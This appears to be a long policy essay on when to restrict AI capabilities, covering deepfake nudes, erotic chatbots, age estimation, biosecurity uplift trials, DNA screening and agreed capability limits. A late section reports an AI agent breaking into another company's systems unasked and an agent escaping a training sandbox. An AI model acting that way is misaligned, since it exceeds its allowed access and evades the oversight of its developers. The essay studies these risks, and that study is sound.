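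Secrecy makes this worse. He can make the picture alone and send it from an anonymous account, so he never faces the disapproval of the 84%. If he shows it to a few friends who laugh, he also gets the wrong impression of what most people think. Schools can correct this mistake, which Bicchieri's account predicts, by telling pupils how many of their classmates object. They can also teach pupils to object aloud, or to report a picture instead of forwarding it, which works on people whose conduct others can see. Every pupil who doesn't forward the picture reduces the harm, though the girl in it has already suffered some.

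A norm is enough by itself when other people can see the conduct, most of them care about it, and a few breaches do little damage. It can sometimes be enough when one of these conditions is missing. Authors' use of AI is hidden, but each breach is minor. Publishing a software flaw too early can do great damage, but the researcher usually signs the work and risks their career. A norm is not enough for sexual deepfakes or phishing, because the conduct is hidden and even a few breaches can do serious damage. Phishers also never meet anyone whose disapproval would matter.

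Tool design can make some of this misuse more visible. A watermark that investigators can trace to an account gives the person who makes a fake nude a reason to expect discovery, though it does little for viewers who already know the image is fake. This deterrent works only on services that keep records, and only against people who don't strip the mark, so it fails with an undressing app whose operator wants no records. Even a campaign that halved the number of makers would leave 30 victims in that school. Since an undressing app has almost no honest users to burden, taking it off the market is a better remedy than relying on shame to deter the last 2%.

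## Harm to oneself, to others and to children

Banning undressing apps is easy to justify because they hurt people other than their users. By contrast, someone who spends every night with a romantic chatbot mostly risks their own sleep, money and friendships. Liberal philosophers have argued for more than 150 years about whether this difference should decide what society may forbid.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something, or stop them, only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". This harm principle allows warnings. If a man is about to step on to a bridge that is sure to collapse and there is no time to tell him, Mill would let an officer pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him choose.

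Mill also discussed poisons, a dual-use product. He opposed banning their sale because people also buy poison for innocent purposes. But he accepted a compulsory warning label and a register in which the seller records who bought the poison and why. The label is a user-facing tool, and the register is close to verified access.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg refined the principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism means stopping people from harming themselves only when their choice isn't really voluntary, because they are mistaken, drunk, deluded or under pressure, or holding them back just long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism means overruling a competent, informed adult for their own good. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. He also thought that the graver and less reversible the risk, the more voluntary we should require the choice to be.

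Warnings and settings work through the user's own decisions, so they suit risks to the user. They can't protect someone else who never agreed to the risk, because that person's safety depends on the goodwill of whoever is endangering them.

Mill's harm principle concerns coercion through law and public opinion. A company whose AI won't write erotica coerces nobody, just as a bookshop that doesn't stock it coerces nobody, so the principle doesn't make the refusal wrong. Under the principle, though, protecting adults from themselves is a weak reason to refuse. The principle applies fully to a law that orders every company to refuse, and it would also count against shaming people out of relationships with chatbots.

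### Adults and erotic chat

OpenAI's stated policy is close to Mill's harm principle. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) describes it as "Treat our adult users like adults", which means extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. Under this policy, ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It shouldn't explain how to commit suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character does.

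OpenAI had nevertheless banned erotica since late 2021. According to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, the ban followed trouble with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's technology. The game sometimes steered players into scenes of sexual violence. Preventing that isn't paternalism, because the players hadn't asked for those scenes.

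In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December. He had acknowledged that OpenAI's tighter rules made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". In the same post, he said OpenAI would still block things that harm others and would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently (reproduced in Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI’s Foray Into Smut*). In Feinberg's terms, he accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism.

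In January 2026 OpenAI's council of outside advisers on well-being unanimously opposed an adult content option for ChatGPT, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that the company shelved the feature indefinitely in March, and Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that it still had no release date.

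Only one of the reasons, the worry about dependence, concerned whether erotica was good for the adults using it. OpenAI's staff had written down several versions of this worry, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and less time for relationships offline. Other reasons were technical or commercial. Models that OpenAI trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which its engineers found hard to filter out. Its estimates of users' ages were wrong about one time in ten. Some investors thought the extra revenue too small to justify the damage to the company's reputation.

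Some employees argued that a ban on erotic chat relies on the same logic once used to ban gay and lesbian content. That is a good reply to objections based on disgust, but it doesn't address the advisers' worry about dependence.

OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That research would be worthwhile, and a trial that randomly gave the feature to some verified adult volunteers would answer more questions than another round of advice.

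### Addiction and mental illness

A person who chooses a chatbot companion may be unable to give it up a few months later. If they want to stop and can't, their continued use isn't a free choice that the harm principle would protect. This is the best objection to letting adults decide for themselves, and neither Mill nor Feinberg can dismiss it, because it is a soft paternalist objection.

It supports something short of a ban, though. Suppose a million adults use an erotic chatbot and 3% of them become compulsive users. Banning it would take something from 970,000 people to protect 30,000. If nobody switched to another chatbot, the ban would do more good than harm only if each compulsive user lost more than 32 times what an ordinary user gained. Some compulsive users would switch, and The Next Web notes that smaller companies, which face less scrutiny, already sell AI erotica. If a third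 of them switched and were no better off, the threshold would rise to about 49 times.

Measures that users choose for themselves fit the problem better. A user could set a nightly limit while calm and have to wait a day before loosening it, much as gamblers can ask betting sites to block them. Few people would turn this on, judging by how few teenagers chose Instagram's reminder to take a break. A company could therefore set a generous limit by default and let adults lift it after a waiting period.

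Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, complains that OpenAI gives its stricter protections to teenagers and doesn't let adults choose them. He takes this as an admission that the company knowingly serves adults a harmful product. That goes too far, since an adult may reasonably want a violent story that a thirteen-year-old shouldn't get. But he is right that an adult who has had an eating disorder, for example, might want the teenage version, and offering it as an option would not restrict anyone.

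Companies also profit from overuse. The Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would probably bring growth and revenue. Mill saw the same problem in the alcohol trade, where he thought sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil and justified requirements on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A rule against chatbots pleading with users not to log off would be such a requirement, restricting the seller but leaving users free to stay.

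Mental illness is a harder case because warnings rely on the judgement that the illness has damaged. Someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission may read the warning as part of the mission. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design reinforces delusions, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. If the allegation is true, the users didn't choose that harm. Unlike erotica, confirmation of one's delusions isn't something adults ask for, so training a model not to provide it takes almost nothing away from other users.

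A classifier that looks for signs of psychosis will mostly flag healthy people, because psychosis is rare. The response to a flag should therefore be mild enough that a novelist flagged by mistake could easily ignore it. For example, the chatbot could stop playing a romantic role and ask how the person is sleeping.

### Sexual images of real people

Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to act later in the Misuse Chain, but they make an exception for undressing apps. They write that there are "certain capabilities that we simply should prefer not to exist", and they welcome restrictions that destroy the whole value of such apps.

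Grok raises a different problem because it is a general chatbot with an image generator. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes Grok, which answers requests publicly on his social network X. The problem began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Users found that Grok would also edit photographs of women and children to remove their clothes. A New York Times analysis in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the nine days before Musk's posts.

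The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With help from AI, it classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million. It found 101 that seemed to show children, which implies about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes widen that range. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the center's definition of sexualised covered swimwear and underwear, and that the researchers didn't look at the prompts, so they couldn't separate pictures of real people who hadn't consented from pictures of invented ones. The number of victims was therefore lower than 3 million, though still probably very large.

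X and xAI added restrictions in stages.

| When | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Only paying users could make images with Grok on X | Paying users could go on undressing people |
| Mid-January | Grok's X account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, and the separate Grok service got a similar block | Reuters still got sexualised images of people |
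| By October | In the UK, the separate Grok service would not make or show pornographic images, and its companion characters would not talk explicitly | The limits on images depended on a UK internet address |

The paywall sharply reduced the number of images, according to the Times. Charging stops people who would make them as a joke, and payment details make the remaining users easier to trace. But the paywall doesn't protect a woman whose harasser has a subscription, and the company earns money from him.

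The rule on real people was right, but Grok didn't reliably follow it. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when the user said that the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't tell who consented doesn't excuse this, because the user had told Grok that the subjects hadn't.

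Grok's UK block on pornographic images goes too far. Ofcom, the British media regulator, says that SpaceXAI introduced it to protect children, but it also applies to every adult in the country. On X, the same group of companies hides pornography only from accounts that haven't passed an age check. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could still see the material, but X has since fixed this. If an age check is good enough on X, SpaceXAI could use one for Grok's pornographic images of invented people and keep the complete block for images of real people.

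### What a ban costs on a general image model

Banning an undressing app places almost no burden on honest users, but limits on a general image model do burden them, and how much depends on what the limits cover. As with business emails and exploits, how large the harm must be to justify refusing depends on the share of requests that are abusive.

- Suppose half of the people who ask a general model to undress somebody in an uploaded photograph lack that person's consent. Refusing is then right if one such picture does more harm than one honest user gains, which is hardly in doubt.
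- Suppose one in fifty requests to show a real person in swimwear is abusive. The harm must then be more than 49 times the benefit. That may be true, but the rule also stops swimwear shops, people editing their own holiday photos and satirists. It would even have stopped Musk's picture of himself.
- When the person in the picture is invented, nobody's consent is missing. Any case for refusing has to rest on something else, such as keeping the picture from children.

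Developers of open-weight image models have fewer ways to target their restrictions precisely. According to Anderljung and Hazell, users of early versions of Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For version 2.0, its developer removed sexual material from the training data, which is harder to undo but also makes the model less useful to painters who want to depict nudes.

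### Laws on undressing tools

British, European and American lawmakers intervene at different points.

| Place | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Crime to create, or ask somebody to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent | 6 February 2026 |
| UK | Crime to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images | 29 June 2026 |
| EU | Ban on AI systems made for this purpose or sold without reasonable safeguards against it | 2 December 2026 |
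| US | Federal crime to publish such images, and a duty on platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2025, and May 2026 for platforms |

Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits an offence if a reasonable person would consider that they made or supplied a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems wide enough to cover a model's weights. The maximum sentence is three years, and a company's directors can also be guilty if they went along with the offence. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without consent.

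These two tests protect a general model fairly well. A reasonable person wouldn't think a photo editor is for undressing people, and if somebody abuses it that way, the developer can point to its safeguards. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, relies on that defence to argue that the offence is proportionate. The Home Office considers it fair to make the accused prove the defence, because the accused knows what steps they took. That is reasonable for a company that keeps records, but harder on a hobbyist who publishes an altered image model and can't control how others use it, a case the memorandum doesn't discuss. Its analysis of the offence also covers fair trials and property but not free expression, the right that limits on a general image model affect most.

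The EU rule bans placing a system on the market for the purpose of making such content, and also bans placing one on the market "without reasonable safety measures", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). General models therefore stay legal as long as their developers take precautions. Ordinary retouching is also allowed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the sexual activity shown.

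The US Take It Down Act came before the Grok episode and doesn't restrict the image generator itself. In January 2026 the Senate also voted to let victims sue the people responsible. Both measures follow the usual preference for acting after misuse, and they don't hinder honest users of image models. But a picture that Grok posts publicly has often done its damage before the Act's 48-hour deadline for removing it.

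Punishment is also slow. Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January and in October still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), more than three months after the offence took effect. Grok made 4.4 million images in nine days. When harm spreads that quickly and victims can't undo it, a block in the generator has to prevent most of it, and the law is mainly useful for making companies install one.

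### Children

Mill limited his harm principle to adults and said that children need protection from their own actions as well as from other people. Defenders of open access mostly agree. When OpenAI loosened its rules for outside apps in October 2025, it wrote that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Altman wrote that for teenagers the company puts safety "ahead of privacy and freedom", and that "minors need significant protection".

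Agreement is widest and the laws are strictest on sexual images of children. A factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a separate offence of possessing or supplying AI tools that generate them, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. Ministers can exempt organisations that test models, which matters because a developer can't show that a model refuses requests for such images unless someone can lawfully make those requests.

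OpenAI combines the block with a warning. Since November 2026, people who ask ChatGPT for such material have seen a message directing them to specialised help, and the company suspends their accounts for 24 hours. The warning may lead some of them to seek help, but children's safety does not depend on this, because ChatGPT refuses the request whether or not they do.

Restrictions on what children themselves may use are more contested. Character.AI let people hold open-ended conversations with invented characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, alleged in a lawsuit that he killed himself at the prompting of one of its chatbots, which he was in love with. The company later settled. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. Afterwards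 they could still make stories and videos with the characters.

This measure was much blunter than parental controls, but those protect only the few teenagers whose parents set them up. A filter on sexual content wouldn't have been enough either, since a teenager can become attached to a character that never says anything explicit. Relationships with characters were what Character.AI offered, so limiting them meant restricting the product itself.

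The announcement was still hard on some teenagers. A shy sixteen-year-old who practised conversations or wrote long fantasy adventures on the platform lost access on the same day as a child in danger, and the most attached users had less than a month to adjust. The rule also treated 17-year-olds like 13-year-olds. Because the company cut the daily limit to zero within weeks, nobody learned whether a limit of, say, half an hour would have been enough for older teenagers. Some teenagers presumably moved to other chatbots. Testers from Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, found that two of those, Grok and Meta AI, sometimes sent teenagers sexual content.

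### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and changed what it will do for them. Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young people and families, says 90% of teenagers use it for studying, according to *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider that cites the Financial Times. Teenagers would therefore lose far more by being shut out of ChatGPT than they did at Character.AI.

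A rule for minors depends on identifying them. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes. Users the model classifies as minors see less violence and sexual content, no romantic role play and no depictions of self-harm. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake with a selfie checked by Persona, an outside company.

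The Journal reported that the system at one point misclassified 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate it would misclassify about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its accuracy was similar to the rest of the industry's and that no system would ever be foolproof.

Mistaking adults for teenagers affects more people than missing teenagers, because ChatGPT has far more adult users. Suppose 800 million adults use it and the model takes 5% of them for minors. Those 40 million adults would join the 88 million teenagers it identifies correctly, so nearly a third of the accounts in the teenage version would belong to adults. If OpenAI made the model more cautious, so that it missed only 6% of teenagers but misjudged 10% of adults, it would protect 6 million more teenagers and restrict 40 million more adults, or almost seven adults for every extra teenager.

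Misjudging more adults as teenagers can still be worth it, because those adults have a reason to correct the mistake and teenagers mistaken for adults don't. If nine in ten of the misjudged adults send a selfie to prove their age, the lasting loss falls on the 4 million extra adults who won't or can't. Most people lose little by going without romantic role play, but an adult writing a novel about self-harm loses much more when that topic is restricted.

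The model reduces everyone's privacy, including that of people it judges correctly, because it has to study how they use the service. Altman argues that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor, but in the same essay he accepts ID checks in some countries as "a privacy compromise for adults". His position is defensible if OpenAI asks for ID only from people it is unsure about. Demanding a passport from every adult would create a record linking names to some of the most private conversations people have, which would be disproportionate for a service that people mostly use for homework and emails.

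Restrictions also deprive teenagers of useful help. Altman wrote that ChatGPT won't discuss suicide with them "even in a creative writing setting". It would therefore refuse to help a girl write a story about a friend's suicide, perhaps when writing would help her most. A narrower rule would let ChatGPT help with the story, leave out any method and give a helpline number.

Altman also said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if the parents couldn't be reached and the danger was imminent. This could save a life, but it could also endanger a teenager whose parents are the problem, and other teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know it might alert someone. Jonas told the Financial Times that OpenAI took longer to add alerts about violence and eating disorders because it had to balance a teenager's privacy against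 the severity of the harm. OpenAI is right to weigh the two, and doing so favours alerts for emergencies over alerts for every worrying remark.

In August 2026 experts complained that OpenAI hadn't published how often its age estimates mistake adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, which relayed an Engadget report. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how many adults the system restricts for each teenager it protects. OpenAI should also break the rates down by age, because mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult does much less harm than mistaking a 13-year-old for one.

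## Severe and irreversible harm

Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, and one such event could do more damage than all the smaller harms a company records in a decade. By contrast, if OpenAI mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult, it can correct the account as soon as somebody notices, and a developer can lift a refusal that turns out to be pointless.

### When one event outweighs the rest

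Suppose that withholding a capability deprives honest users of 500,000 units of benefit a year, but prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause 10 billion units of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is 10 billion ÷ 10,000, or 1 million units a year, which is twice the benefit that honest users lose. If they lost 2 million units a year, their loss would be twice the expected harm prevented.

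A developer probably couldn't detect this risk from its records, as with other rare catastrophes. Even without the restriction, there is a 99.8% chance that the disaster would not happen in 20 years.

The answer also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The restriction that costs 500,000 units is worthwhile if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 20,000, and the one that costs 2 million if it is above 1 in 5,000. We can't distinguish these probabilities from experience, because a century without a disaster would be 99.5% likely at the lower one and 98% likely at the higher one. It would take about 15,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 5,000. Estimates therefore have to come from studying each step an attacker must complete, and informed people can easily disagree by far more than the factor of four between these two thresholds.

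This uncertainty makes the argument easy to abuse. Someone who imagines a loss of 10 trillion units needs only a 1 in 10 million chance to reach the same expected loss, and hardly anyone could refute such a small probability. To limit this abuse, whoever proposes a restriction should describe how the capability would lead to the disaster, with some evidence for each step. They should also count the rare disasters that the restriction itself could cause, such as a biology filter slowing vaccine work during a pandemic.

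Irreversibility matters most for timing. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring honest users 2 million units a year, and that the yearly chance of the disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then about 5 million units a year, so the developer shouldn't publish today. But if a year of testing would show which chance is right, the developer should test before making a final decision. If the chance is the lower one, publishing gains 1.9 million units a year from then on, which permanent withholding would give up. If it is the higher one, the developer can keep the weights private and avoid a mistake that nobody could reverse.

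Governments have the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### How much AI helps with biology

Biological weapons are the usual example of severe and irreversible harm. An attacker has to know what to make, obtain the materials and do delicate laboratory work. AI may help much more with some of these steps than with others.

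*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants got no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

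Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

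AI helped far more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken, but this comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI. The sample was also small, as ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests the novices could have got more help than they did. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

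There seems to be no published controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists, so the evidence about experts is indirect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the best model in one test correctly answered 43.8% of questions about laboratory problems in virology, while virologists answering in their own specialities got 22.1%. The review suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but hardly any participants had much experience.

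The most recent trial used a newer model but provides weaker evidence. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a small group of novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and an expert graded their plans. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it covered only one pathogen and its results were not statistically significant. Comparing Beam with a rival model is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but it shows little about how much the two models have in common.

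To apply the results from Hong and colleagues to the earlier example, suppose the yearly chance of the disaster without AI is 1 in 10,000, and AI multiplies it by the same factor as it multiplied success in the laboratory. The second assumption is crude, because completing an exercise is very different from carrying out an attack.

| AI multiplies the chance by | Change in expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
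| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | −260,000 units |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | +420,000 units |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | +1,620,000 units |

A restriction that removed all the added risk at a cost of 500,000 units would narrowly fail on the central estimate and easily pass on the highest one. If the chance of an attack without AI were 1 in 1,000, every estimate would be ten times as large, and even the restriction that costs 2 million units would pass on the central one. A bigger trial would narrow the range of multipliers, but it wouldn't show how likely an attack is without AI.

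Companies have acted without waiting for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In 2026, Anthropic added a very broad biology filter to Claude Fable 5. Some precaution is reasonable because the two large trials tested old models, but that doesn't settle how broad a filter should be.

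### Restricting models and screening DNA

The argument for restricting models is that little can be done once the harm has begun. When a virus is spreading, doctors can isolate and treat patients, but a vaccine may arrive too late for many people. A refusal comes before the attacker has obtained anything, and it may be enough to end a half-hearted plan. Few honest people need help producing one of the most dangerous viruses, and a developer can vet those who do. Withholding that help meets all three of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting a capability, as long as the developer withholds nothing more.

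Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to act at later steps. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. They would screen orders of synthetic DNA, use AI to assess the risks of new compounds, track access to dangerous materials, and have trusted experts try to get past these defences to find gaps. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. The laboratory trial supports their argument, since more than nine in ten participants failed with or without AI.

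Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. By 2025 many of the largest suppliers voluntarily screened orders this way through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The US government had planned to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without new ones. Britain's 2024 screening guidance was also voluntary.

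Tests have found serious gaps in the screening. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated versions of the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. AI may keep finding new gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on a test of evading screening.

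Whether screening can replace restrictions on models depends a lot on that result. For the disaster with an expected loss of 1 million units a year, suppose a broad restriction on biology would halve the chance of an attack. Good screening would stop 90% of attempts, or only 50% if AI helped attackers evade it.

| Measures in place | Expected yearly loss if AI can't help evade screening | Expected yearly loss if it can |
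|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Broad restriction | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Screening | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Screening, and no AI help with evading it | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Screening and broad restriction | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If AI can't help attackers evade screening, the broad restriction and screening are largely substitutes. The restriction saves 500,000 units by itself but only 50,000 once screening is in place. If AI can help, they are complements, but a narrow restriction provides most of the savings. Withholding help with evading screening saves 400,000 units and affects hardly any honest users except people who test screening software, whom a developer can vet. Blocking the rest of biology as well saves only another 50,000.

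These figures assume much better screening than existed in 2025. If screening stopped only a fifth of attempts, a broad restriction would save a further 400,000 units a year. Weak screening is therefore a reason to restrict models for now and relax the restrictions if screening improves.

Restrictions on models also weaken with time. Goemans and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain in *Position* that a model can become more capable after its developer has tested it. Users can give it more computing time for each answer, connect it to other software, or combine it with data that the developer never had. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Once somebody finds a good way to connect a model to other tools, the method spreads freely. Goemans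 and colleagues therefore want resilience to complement rules for models, not replace them.

### The nuclear comparison

People who want strict limits on AI often cite efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The success was only partial, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and then tested a bomb. Limiting the spread also took decades of diplomacy, international inspections and sometimes military confrontation.

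Nonproliferation worked as well as it did partly because a bomb needs a rare material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope used in bombs. Most power stations use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Enrichment requires large plants that are hard to build and hide. Inspectors can also weigh the material and measure its enrichment, so they can distinguish a power programme from a weapons programme before anyone has a bomb.

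Training the most capable AI models also has a physical bottleneck, because it takes enormous data centres. But the finished model is a file that people can copy, and matching its abilities gets cheaper every year. Enrichment levels distinguish nuclear fuel from weapons material, but no similar measurement distinguishes a peaceful question from a hostile one. Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments didn't have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas new dual-use digital technologies will keep appearing, and each will prompt new calls for control.

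In biology, synthetic DNA is a closer equivalent to uranium than an AI model is. An attacker who builds a virus from its sequence needs the DNA, and a supplier can inspect the order. The comparison isn't exact, because some pathogens occur in nature and laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA.

AI also differs from uranium in a way that favours limits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models' outputs and from methods American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on the leading companies could then last longer than estimates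 of a few months suggest, but only while those companies stay ahead and all comply.

### When the AI system causes the harm

Restrictions on biology target people who want to do harm, but an AI agent can also act against the wishes of both its developer and its user. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so without anyone asking it to. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

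User-facing tools do little against severe and irreversible harm. A confirmation step helps only if the agent waits for approval and the user understands what it plans to do. During training, there may be no user. Norms can influence the people who build AI, but social disapproval doesn't restrain a program that doesn't follow its instructions.

The objections to restricting users are also weaker here. Kapoor and Narayanan object to measures that burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, but a developer is responsible for what its own system does. Users lose only improvements they haven't had yet. One company's restraint also does more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, because a fraudster can switch to another company's model, while a system that nobody trains can't escape. Suppose each of five companies has a 1% chance a year of disastrously losing control of a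 system. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If one company stops, it falls to 3.9%, assuming the other four don't speed up to take its place.

The case for limits therefore depends on whether developers can understand and control what they are building. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) doubted that they can. He recalled that early results in mid-2023 convinced him he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. In September 2026 he believed that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers agreed on shared standards.

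### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on standards for how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they want the rules to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind its rivals.

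As a measure, they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The developer gives the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens,

Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss

A model that gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning that on average it is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

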